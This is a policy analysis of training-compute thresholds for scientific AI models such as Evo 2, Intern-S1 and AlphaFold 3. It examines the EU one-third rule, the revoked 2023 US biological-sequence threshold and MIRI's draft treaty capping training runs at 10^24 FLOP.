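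Meta's Galactica, from 2022, is an early language model for science. Meta trained it from scratch, mostly on scientific text, with some protein and gene databases, so its totals with and without a base model's training are the same. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version, with 120 billion parameters, took over 10^23 FLOP. Llama-molinst-protein-7b followed a year later. Its developers used less computing power by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B, a general model, on instructions about proteins.

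### C2S-Scale

C2S-Scale 27B, from Google and Yale University, analyses single cells. Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a cell, which produces a long list of numbers. The Yale team's software converts that list into a "sentence" of gene names, ordered by activity, so that a language model can process it. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that the model generated a new hypothesis about cancer cells and that experiments on living cells then supported it.

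The van Dijk Lab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card* identifies the base as Gemma 2 27B, one of Google's open models. The usual figure for Gemma 2's training data is 13 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (2.7 × 10^10) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is nearly as much as Evo 2, before any training on cells.

The added compute is less certain. *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* describes a training corpus of "over one billion tokens". Training on one billion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 13,000 times less than training the base model. This estimate is probably too low. Featherless AI, a hosting company, mentions more than 57 million cells in its summary of the model, *C2S-Scale-Gemma-2-27B*. A billion tokens would be only about 18 per cell, too few for a useful list of genes. At 1,000 tokens per cell, one pass through the data would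 take 57 billion tokens and 9.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The base model would still account for more than 99 per cent of the cumulative compute.

*Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) calls this kind of specialised training computationally expensive. This is true for a university laboratory, since eight H100s at 30 per cent utilisation would need about 45 days to perform 9.2 × 10^21 FLOP. But at $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $17,000, compared with about $4 million to repeat Gemma 2's training on the same type of chip.

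### Intern-S1 and active parameters

*Intern-S1* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes much heavier scientific training. The model handles text, images, molecular structures and measurements taken over time, such as earthquake recordings. Its developers started from Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, of which it uses about 22 billion for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called a router scores the available blocks of parameters, or experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The other experts do no multiplication for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. They take up memory but add no FLOP, so the number to put in the formula is the active parameters, not the total. With the usual figure of 36 trillion training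 tokens, the base model's compute is:

6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 235 billion of Qwen3's parameters would mistakenly give 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its actual training compute is about half the threshold.

Shanghai AI Laboratory then trained the model on 5 trillion more tokens of text, over half of them from scientific fields.

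6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

A further stage used about 250 billion tokens of text and images. The developers give Intern-S1's active parameters as 28 billion, which includes a 6-billion-parameter component they attached for processing images. Counting all 28 billion for this stage adds about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. This brings the added compute to about 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP before reinforcement learning, and the cumulative total to about 5.5 × 10^24. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow Intern-S1 if only the added compute counted, but the cumulative total is more than five times the cap.

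Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits data into tokens. Intern-S1's tokenizer fits up to 70 per cent more characters of chemical notation into each token than those of several other leading models. At that rate, training on the same molecules would take about 40 per cent fewer tokens and about 40 per cent less compute.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes how the same laboratory expanded Intern-S1 to a trillion parameters by adding experts initialised from the existing ones, while keeping the number of active parameters at about 22 billion. Training on another 6 trillion tokens took 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the cumulative total now covers three generations of models.

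| Model | Base model | Base (FLOP) | Added (FLOP) | Cumulative (FLOP) | Cumulative divided by added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica 120B | None | – | over 10^23 | over 10^23 | 1 |
| C2S-Scale 27B | Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^20 to 9.2 × 10^21 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 230 to 13,000 |
| Intern-S1 | Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 7.8 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Intern-S1 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 7.9 |

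Five more rounds the size of the last one would take the cumulative total past 10^25 FLOP, although none of them would exceed 10^24 by itself.

### The European Union's one-third rule

Under EU law, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model may become responsible for the result. The European Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

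The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would therefore cover a modification to a large model but not the same modification to a small one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. A modifier that exceeds it usually has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

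Yale would not become a provider of C2S-Scale by this test. The threshold is a third of Gemma 2's compute, or 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is at least 76 times the estimates of the added compute. Even if each of the 57 million cells had filled the 32,768-token context that Featherless AI lists, a single pass would have taken only 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's role complicates this, because the Commission treats later work by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. If Google counts as the modifier, C2S-Scale is legally a later stage of Gemma 2, however little compute was added.

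Intern-S1's added compute is about 15 per cent of Qwen3's, less than half the threshold of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so Shanghai AI Laboratory would not become the provider either. Intern-S1-Pro comes closer to the threshold. The two rounds of training total 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 31 per cent of Qwen3's compute, and about 9 × 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning across both models would be enough to exceed the threshold. If Intern-S1 counts as the original model instead, the second round adds only about 15 per cent. The Commission's guidelines don't say whether to add successive modifications together.

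A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. Intern-S1 would exceed the lower threshold by a factor of 21. Its laboratory could avoid the fixed threshold by estimating Qwen3's training compute from its public size and token count, but a team adapting a less open model might not be able to.

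There also seems to be a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts inherited compute towards this threshold, so if a company takes a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24, the resulting model exceeds it, at 1.1 × 10^25. But the company would not normally become the provider, because it added only 22 per cent of the original compute, and the base model's developer never exceeded 10^25. It is therefore unclear who would have to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the model without a notification.

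### Research assistants that train nothing

Google's AI co-scientist proposes research hypotheses, then criticises and ranks them, by calling Google's general-purpose model, Gemini, many times. It may have needed no training of its own. Epoch AI's database of biology models lists the model that a developer fine-tuned in one field and the models that an assistant calls in another.

An assistant of the second kind adds no training compute, so a cap on training can affect it only through its base model. If the Gemini version behind AI co-scientist used about as much compute as Gemini Ultra, roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped Google from training it, but a cap of 10^26 would not. Under the lower cap, developers could still connect the assistant to a smaller model without retraining anything, although its hypotheses would probably get worse. The assistant could also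 keep using a large model trained before the cap took effect, unless the law also restricted running such models.

Training totals don't include the compute used to run the assistant. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10^20 FLOP to process a billion tokens, at two operations per active parameter for each token. That is slightly more than the lower estimate for C2S-Scale's scientific training.

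EU law similarly distinguishes a model from a system that uses it. A company that builds an assistant on another firm's model is normally responsible only for the assistant. The one exception does not depend on training. The Commission treats the company as the model's provider if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company offers the assistant there anyway.

### Should the base model count?

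A cap that ignored inherited compute would be easy to evade. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10^23, save the parameters and declare the next stage a new model. Ten such stages would produce a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP without breaking the rule. Requiring a different company to run each stage would not help much, since companies can cooperate or set up subsidiaries.

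Compute inherited from the base model also contributes to what the finished model can do. Shanghai AI Laboratory compared Intern-S1-Pro with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying dataset. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on 17 of 21 tasks and averaged 52, against 39 for the biology model. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the larger base, because the laboratory also improved the data and trained on general material at the same time. Scientific training also doesn't turn a general model into a narrow one. *Intern-S1-Pro* reports a score of 93 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition and strong results in programming, so the laboratory would find it hard to claim the EU's exclusion for narrow models.

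The argument against counting the base model's compute is that the fine-tuner neither chose nor paid for it. Anyone can download Gemma 2. If its original training counted, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid a student from fine-tuning it on data from a single cell, but would do nothing about the copies already in circulation. A small laboratory may also be unable to tell whether its work is legal, because many companies don't disclose how much compute they used to train their models.

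Preventing developers from splitting a training run to stay under the limit matters more for a cap, which would otherwise be easy to evade. Scientific fine-tuning that uses little compute could have its own allowance. Anyone could add a limited amount of compute to a model that is already public, with a running total for each chain of models so that nobody could use the allowance repeatedly. The allowance would have to be a fixed amount, because copying the EU's one-third rule would permit 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP of further training on Qwen3, which is more than the entire cap. A fixed allowance of 10^22 FLOP would cover both estimates for C2S-Scale but not Intern-S1, whose scientific training alone used more compute than xTrimoPGLM-100B. The draft treaty also sets a separate limit on post-training.

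## The 2023 US limit for models trained on biological sequences

In 2023 the Biden administration treated biological models more strictly than other AI, whereas an allowance for scientific fine-tuning would treat science more leniently. *Executive Order 14110* set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds determined which models had to be reported and did not limit how much computing power developers could use.

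### What developers had to report

Companies training these models had the same duties as those training the largest chatbots, including sharing the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The Biden administration's list of subjects for these tests included whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop or obtain biological weapons. Until official guidance on testing appeared, companies had to share only the results of tests they had already run.

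Biologists would have had few test results to report. Epoch AI's 2026 survey of biology models found documented risk assessments for only 2.5 per cent and tests for dangerous abilities for 2.3 per cent, and most of those were large language models. The security duty also suited biology models poorly, because a plan to prevent theft is of little use for a model that its developer gives away. Epoch AI's 2024 review found that the vast majority of sequence models were free to download.

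The order gives no reason for choosing 10^23. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the lower threshold meant more oversight for biological models than for general-purpose ones, but didn't explain the number either. The administration set the threshold before it had the evidence it was asking for. The same order told the Department of Homeland Security to report on which types of AI model might help someone make biological and other weapons, and commissioned a National Academies study of models trained on biological data.

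A plausible explanation is that officials wanted to cover the next generation of models. Heim and Koessler note that the 10^26 threshold was probably higher than the training compute of every general-purpose model at the time, and 10^23 was higher than that of nearly every biological model.

Like the general threshold, the biological one was temporary. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required quarterly reports from anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations. The department left the biological threshold to "a separate survey", without giving a date for the survey or explaining the threshold's value.

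The two thresholds would have applied to very different organisations. The department expected its rule to affect at most 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms. A university could afford a run of 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $190,000 on H100 chips, assuming 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The proposed definition of "company" was broad enough to include universities and research centres.

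President Trump revoked the order four months later, less than 15 months after it set the biological threshold. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 rescinded executive actions.

### Models over the line, then and now

Epoch AI's 2024 review of nearly a hundred biological sequence models found one above the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. That model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the threshold by a factor of six. The true factor may be higher, because the model's developers wrote in July 2023 that training was still going on. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

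The order probably didn't apply to the one model above the threshold, because the model's developers are Chinese and the Commerce Department's proposed rule covered only American organisations and people in the United States. The threshold may therefore have applied to no known model when it was new.

That soon changed. At least five models known in late 2026 are clearly above 10^23 FLOP and learned mostly from sequences:

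| Model | Developer | Training compute as a multiple of 10^23 | Would the order have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | Arc Institute, US | 22.5 | Probably, if trained before the revocation |
| EDEN-28B | Basecamp Research, UK | 19.5 | No: British, and announced after the revocation |
| ESM3, largest | EvolutionaryScale, US | 10.7 | Yes |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Tsinghua and BioMap, China | 6 | Probably not |
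| ESMC 6B | EvolutionaryScale, US | 2.4 | Depends on how the order defines a model |

Arc released Evo 2 a month after the order was revoked, but the order had covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models. ESM3 also learned from protein structures and descriptions of function, though it is hard to argue that sequences were a minor part of its data.

At least five models exceed the limit. There may be more, because Epoch AI found compute estimates for only a small subset of the models in its 2026 survey, and companies may have larger models that they haven't published. ESMFold2 would also exceed the limit if its total included the compute used to train the language model it is built on, and so would Evo 2 20B if Arc trained it from scratch.

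The 7B version of Evo 2 took an estimated 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 2 per cent below the threshold. This is the formula's 9.4 × 10^22 plus 5 per cent for attention. Estimates based on a published paper are not that precise, so only Arc could say with confidence whether the model is above or below the threshold.

The order's wording is inconsistent about whether the reporting duties covered ESMC 6B. The duties fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters and being useful in a wide range of contexts. ESMC has 6 billion parameters, but the clause with the two thresholds covered "any model" above them. The Federal Register notice describes the duties as meant for dual-use foundation models that also meet the technical conditions, which would exempt ESMC. But that reading, applied strictly, might exempt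 every model that works only on biology and leave the 10^23 threshold with almost nothing to cover.

### What "primarily" leaves out

The Biden administration defined "omics" and "synthetic biology" in the order, but not "primarily" or "biological sequence data". The missing definitions matter a good deal for structure predictors, but not for Evo 2, which was trained only on DNA.

AlphaFold 3 takes in sequences and learns to predict the positions of atoms. Its data are mostly sequences by volume. A protein of 400 amino acids has roughly 3,200 atoms besides hydrogen, so its structure contains about 9,600 coordinates. An alignment of 1,000 related sequences contains 400,000 letters, about forty times as many. But AlphaFold 3 learns to reproduce measured structures, and it couldn't learn to fold anything from the sequences alone. Epoch AI included AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold in its collection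 of sequence models, which suggests that people who worked with the data found the broader reading natural.

AlphaFold 3 probably took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, so its developers would have had nothing to report on either reading. Estimates for its open reproduction, OpenFold3-preview2, run from 9.2 × 10^22 to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on utilisation and on whether the total includes the compute used to generate the predictions in its training data. Whether its team would have had to file a report depends on which total is correct and which reading applies.

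A more serious gap concerns large models that mix biology with other data. Epoch AI gives the example of a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP on about ten trillion tokens. The 7 billion or so protein sequences in public databases, at an average of 200 amino acids, come to 1.4 trillion tokens. The developer could include every one and biology would still be only 14 per cent of the data. If every token takes the same amount of computation, the share spent on proteins is:

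10^25 × (1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 10^13) = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 14 times the biological threshold and more than ESM3's entire training run used. Yet the developer would not have had to report the model, because the data as a whole were not primarily biological and the total was below 10^26. Galactica, a smaller but real example, took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI concluded that it was probably exempt because biology was a minority of its data.

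Fine-tuning creates a similar gap. Suppose a laboratory takes a language model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it on DNA with another 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The laboratory would have had no duty to report, whether or not the original training counts. If it counts, the data are mostly text, and if only the new stage counts, the data are biological but the compute is below the limit.

Lawmakers could close both gaps by counting only the compute spent on biological sequences. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then cross the threshold once sequences made up 1 per cent of its training data, a share that a developer is unlikely to include by accident. But the government would have to know what was in the training data as well as how much compute the developer used, and companies guard that information closely.

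### Whether compute is a guide to biological risk

Even a perfectly worded threshold would miss many of the models that worry biosecurity researchers. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) argue that compute limits suit large language models but not tools that predict or design biological molecules. Accurate predictions reduce the laboratory work needed to develop both vaccines and harmful agents, and design tools could help someone evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) names RFdiffusion as an example of a tool with both medical and harmful uses. Its successor, RFdiffusion3, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about 3% of the threshold.

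Moulange and colleagues use RoseTTAFold as their main example. It was trained for four weeks on eight V100 chips, which they estimate took no more than 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $10,000. They describe this as three orders of magnitude below the threshold, but the gap is a factor of 270. Their estimate also isn't really a maximum. They assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 62 per cent utilisation, which gives 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP at the V100's full 16-bit speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. That is still a factor of 67 below the threshold.

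A threshold low enough to cover such models would apply to a large part of academic biology. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold that covered them would bring many developers into scope. Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, and most of those models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.

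The same survey supports a deeper objection, because Epoch AI concludes that the supply and quality of data hold back biological AI more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities most open to misuse. Evo 2 is the furthest above the threshold, yet its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and it is one of the few biology models whose developers tested for dangerous abilities before release. Meanwhile, 38 models in the survey were trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, and few, if any, of them are likely to have used 10^23 FLOP. Some of that work is valuable, such as tracking new variants, but a regulator looking for risk would want to know about the viral data before the size of the training run.

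Leaving dangerous data out of training is only a partial safeguard. Epoch AI notes that if the developer publishes the model's parameters, someone else can fine-tune it on the missing sequences. This is one reason to pay attention to large models, because a broad model gives that person a better starting point than a small one.

Heim and Koessler take roughly this view. They doubt that compute thresholds make sense for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, but think they could make sense for broad models trained on large amounts of sequence data, such as ESM3. Their main test is whether more compute reliably produces a more capable and therefore riskier model. In 2024 they found little research on this for biology. Results from ESMC, ESM3 and EDEN have since shown that larger runs improve predictions fairly steadily, which strengthens the case for a threshold on such models. But these results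 measure how well models predict contacts within proteins, hidden amino acids and the next letter of DNA, and do not show that the danger grows at the same rate.

Their other test is how many developers a threshold would affect. Judging by the published record, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would affect few developers, and they would only have to report. This seems a modest burden for a handful of organisations that each spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on a training run, and the government would learn about the broadest models before anyone could download them.

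One weakness of the reply is that a threshold meant to reach the models that others build on would have missed ESM2, the most common base for fine-tuned biology models. Even the largest version of ESM2 probably took only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

A government can therefore defend using compute as one reason to ask questions about a biological model, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. Moulange and colleagues would put more effort into testing models for dangerous abilities, controlling access to the risky ones and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works at the point where a design becomes a physical substance, whatever the size of the model that produced it. The 2023 executive order included a version of screening for federally funded research, though CSET warned that this would not stop someone working without federal funding.

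### No clear successor

No law appears to have revived a compute threshold specific to biology since January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the general threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's thresholds for general-purpose models are no lower for biology. A pending bill is harder to rule out, since American state legislatures consider many AI proposals every year.

The largest known biological model, Evo 2, was trained with 44 times less computing power than the thresholds in the two state laws. Its developers would have had to report it under a federal rule that no longer exists. No American compute threshold now requires them to report even a successor trained with 40 times as much computing power.

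## A draft treaty that would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP

No law described so far would stop the Arc Institute from training a larger successor to Evo 2, but a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to stop developers from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until it can be built safely. In November 2025, its policy researchers published the full text of the draft treaty, which is meant to achieve this.

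*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict research into better training methods. No government has adopted the text, and its drafters accept that the political will doesn't yet exist.

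### The limits

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run of up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed after declaration and approval, with monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden without an exemption |
| Further training of a finished model ("post-training") above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Cluster of chips faster than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

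The draft has a stricter counting rule than the European Commission's. A run's total is either the number of operations the chips perform or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A 32-bit operation would presumably count as two 16-bit operations, because the draft's measure of chip capacity weights operations by their number of bits. This could raise the totals of some scientific models, such as UMA, which Meta fine-tuned in 32-bit arithmetic.

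### Why the cap is so low

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the 10^24 FLOP cap by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes even the largest models of the time as not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The researchers still chose a much lower limit, mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws predict the size of a model's errors, but not what it could do in the world, and they assume that training methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right response is to brake hard.

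The researchers also wanted to allow for progress during the one or two years they imagined would pass before the treaty took effect. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, after two years a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start.

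They call their numbers a best guess and say they "aren't tied to these specific thresholds". Under the draft, a technical body would propose changes, which either the United States or China could veto. The body's Director-General could also change a limit immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. A training run that was legal when it started could therefore become illegal before it finished.

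### A successor to Evo 2

Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than twice the cap, so the treaty would forbid a new model of the same size. Arc could still train a smaller one. A model with 17 billion parameters could go through all 8.84 trillion letters of Evo 2's dataset once:

6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (8.84 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Arc says that its 20-billion-parameter version matches the 40B, which suggests that a model trained within the treaty's limit could be nearly as good. That depends on whether Arc trained the 20B from scratch, because a version made from the 40B would have relied on a training run that the treaty forbids.

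Arc could instead continue training Evo 2. The draft treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. That is enough to train the 40B model on about 410 billion more letters, or 4 per cent of the number it has already processed. It would not be enough to repeat Evo 2's long-context phase, which used 600 billion letters.

Under Article II, the coalition would assume that any unauthorised training run above the limits was an attempt to create superintelligence, even if the model was trained only on DNA. The laboratory would then have to prove that its work was harmless. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber operations or military strikes on the chips. The draft requires such actions to be necessary and proportionate, and an attack on a genomics laboratory would almost certainly not meet that requirement.

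### What the exemption leaves open

Arc's best option would be to ask for an exemption. Article IV lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", and for anything else the Director-General considers safe. An exemption could allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP. For smaller runs that need approval, it could make approval by inspectors the default.

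It is unclear whether Evo 2 would count as medical technology. The model can help identify harmful mutations, but much of its use is in basic biology. EDEN-28B, which Basecamp built to design medicines, fits the category better. Weather forecasting isn't on the list, so it would depend on the Director-General's judgement.

The draft doesn't define "safe" either. The treaty is about superintelligence, and a DNA model poses little risk of that, but a Director-General might still refuse an exemption because the model could help someone design a virus. Scher and colleagues also set no deadline for a decision and no upper limit on the compute used in an exempt run. The clause mentions runs above 10^24 FLOP but not the separate post-training limit, so even a laboratory with an exemption might be unable to keep training Evo 2.

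Article VIII of the treaty restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, but permits and encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, also lists scientific discovery among the permitted uses. These provisions probably would not exempt a large DNA model from the training cap, because Article IV forbids "any training run" above the cap, and its exemption clause would have little purpose if scientific work were already exempt.

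*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related, undated draft from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. It sets the same compute limits but handles exemptions differently. An exemption would need the votes of two-thirds of a 15-member council, so no single country could block it. However, the draft has no clause protecting research on specific applications.

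### A new AlphaFold 3

The conventional estimate of AlphaFold 3's training compute is about 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the treaty, a laboratory would need permission to train a similar model. If AlphaFold 3's chips ran as inefficiently as AlphaFold 2's, the total would be about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and the laboratory would not need permission. A developer that knows its own software could count the operations to determine which rule applies.

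To get permission, the laboratory would have to hand over all its training code, give the technical body's staff supervised access to all its data, and estimate the run's compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

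For a university working with public protein structures, this would mostly mean delay. The November draft gives inspectors no deadline. In the sister draft, a run counts as approved after 30 days without a response, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. A drug company would have more to lose, because its private measurements may be worth more than the model. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from removing data and would protect trade secrets, but the technical body would share information about the run with both governments.

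Scientists also adjust training as they go, as AlphaFold 3's developers did when they changed the mix of data. Under the treaty, the technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance and the laboratory would report each one it made, but developers often can't predict which changes they will need.

Trial runs could cause a different problem, because the draft's definition of a training run includes large "hyperparameter searches", in which developers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. If inspectors treated a whole search as one run, training about 24 full-size versions of AlphaFold 3 would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Few laboratories would come close, because most trial versions are much smaller.

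The chip rules would apply as well. AlphaFold 3's 256 A100s had a combined speed of about 81 H100s, five times the limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster. The laboratory could stay within that limit by training the model on 16 H100s for about 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation, but it would still need approval for the run. MIRI describes 16 H100s as roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. A laboratory with only the 32 chips used to train GraphCast or Aurora would be under the limit, with the equivalent of about 9 or 10 H100s respectively. However, chips in the same building count together, so neighbouring research groups could exceed the limit even if they worked separately.

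### The list of approved techniques

Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only the AI methods on a list that the technical body maintains. This rule is meant to stop developers from getting around the cap with better algorithms. MIRI explains that monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the treaty, while inspectors would treat newer ones as evidence of forbidden research.

This could slow scientific work that uses far less computing power than the cap allows, because progress in scientific AI often comes from new designs, such as AlphaFold 3's use of diffusion or Evo 2's mixture of convolutions and attention. If the treaty had taken effect before either model was developed, that model's developers would have needed the technical body to add their methods to the list.

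Getting a method onto the list would require evidence that it works, and collecting that evidence can take a lot of compute. When Ku and colleagues compared designs for DNA models, they trained several models with 7 billion parameters on 400 billion letters each. Each took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to make it subject to the list. Researchers with an unlisted design would have to test it on smaller models and hope that the results held at full size.

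Some inventions would also be useful outside science. A way to process a million letters of DNA with less computation might also reduce the computation needed to train a chatbot on long documents, and the treaty restricts that kind of efficiency gain. The technical body would have to decide whether such a method belongs to biology or to general AI, and Scher and colleagues don't explain how a scientist would apply or how long a decision would take. Allowing a technique used only in science, such as a new way to represent the angles between atoms, should be easier to justify.

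### Continued use of existing models

Scientists could keep using AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2 because the treaty would restrict training, not the use of existing models. MIRI confirms that people could keep using even those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. One practical reason, according to Scher and colleagues, is that developers have published the parameters of many such models, so nobody could prevent their use.

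Scientists could also adapt these models. For models older than the treaty, the compute used to train the original wouldn't count towards the post-training limit. Yale could repeat C2S-Scale's training on cell data without approval, since even the higher estimate of the compute it took is just under 10^22 FLOP. The treaty would forbid the scientific training that turned Qwen3 into Intern-S1, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft's limits apply to each run, and Article IV has no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. Inspectors could refuse a series of large runs meant to evade the cap, but runs below 10^22 FLOP wouldn't need their approval.

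The hardware rules could still hinder scientific computing. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster faster than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, though owners could keep using the chips remotely. If inspectors couldn't verify that a facility's chips weren't being used for forbidden training, the facility would have to switch them off. The definition of a covered cluster includes "every supercomputer", so conventional climate and chemistry simulations would run on monitored machines too. The technical body could limit the speed or numerical precision of those machines to prevent their use for AI, but many simulations need high precision.

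### How long and how much money 10^24 FLOP takes

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because so small a cluster would take about two years to reach the cap. MIRI gives the figure as 730 days. The calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at twice its 16-bit speed, and 50 per cent utilisation:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, the same chips would need about five years. At the 4 per cent utilisation that Cheng and colleagues measured for AlphaFold 2, the chips would need about 50 years. A hidden cluster of this size is therefore a poor way to train a large scientific model, although MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't find such clusters reliably.

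MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, based on October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's newer B200 chips, again with 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation. On H100s at $2 an hour, with 16-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent utilisation, the same run would cost $1.9 million, about the same as ESM3's. At 4 per cent utilisation it would cost $14 million. These figures cover only chip rental for the final run. Salaries and failed experiments could bring the total for even an efficient project into the high millions.

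### Caps that fall as algorithms improve

If a government lowered the cap to keep pace with better training methods, at Ho and colleagues' rate of threefold a year, the cap after t years would be:

cap = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

After about 16 months, the limit would fall below the 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP used to train ESMC 6B, and after about three years it would fall below the conventional estimate for AlphaFold 3. Ho and colleagues measured progress in language models, and methods for proteins or weather may improve more slowly. In that case, scientists would lose compute without gaining enough efficiency to compensate.

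MIRI's researchers want to restrict research into better methods so that the cap could stay at 10^24 FLOP. The restrictions would be hard to enforce, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. The restrictions would help scientists by making a falling cap less likely, but they are also the reason for the list of approved techniques.

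### Other treaty drafts

An earlier draft treaty with the same cap would restrict science much more. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes to ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, including their "possession and use", so biologists would have to delete ESM3 and Evo 2. Regulation would start at 10^21 FLOP, roughly the direct count for GraphCast, and developers above that level would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. The articles that set these obligations have no exemption for science or medicine.

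Miotti also expects the limits to fall as algorithms improve, and would have countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. His draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but includes no rule for converting the 8-bit and 16-bit operations that most large models use. If two 16-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, his cap would allow about twice as much 16-bit training as MIRI's.

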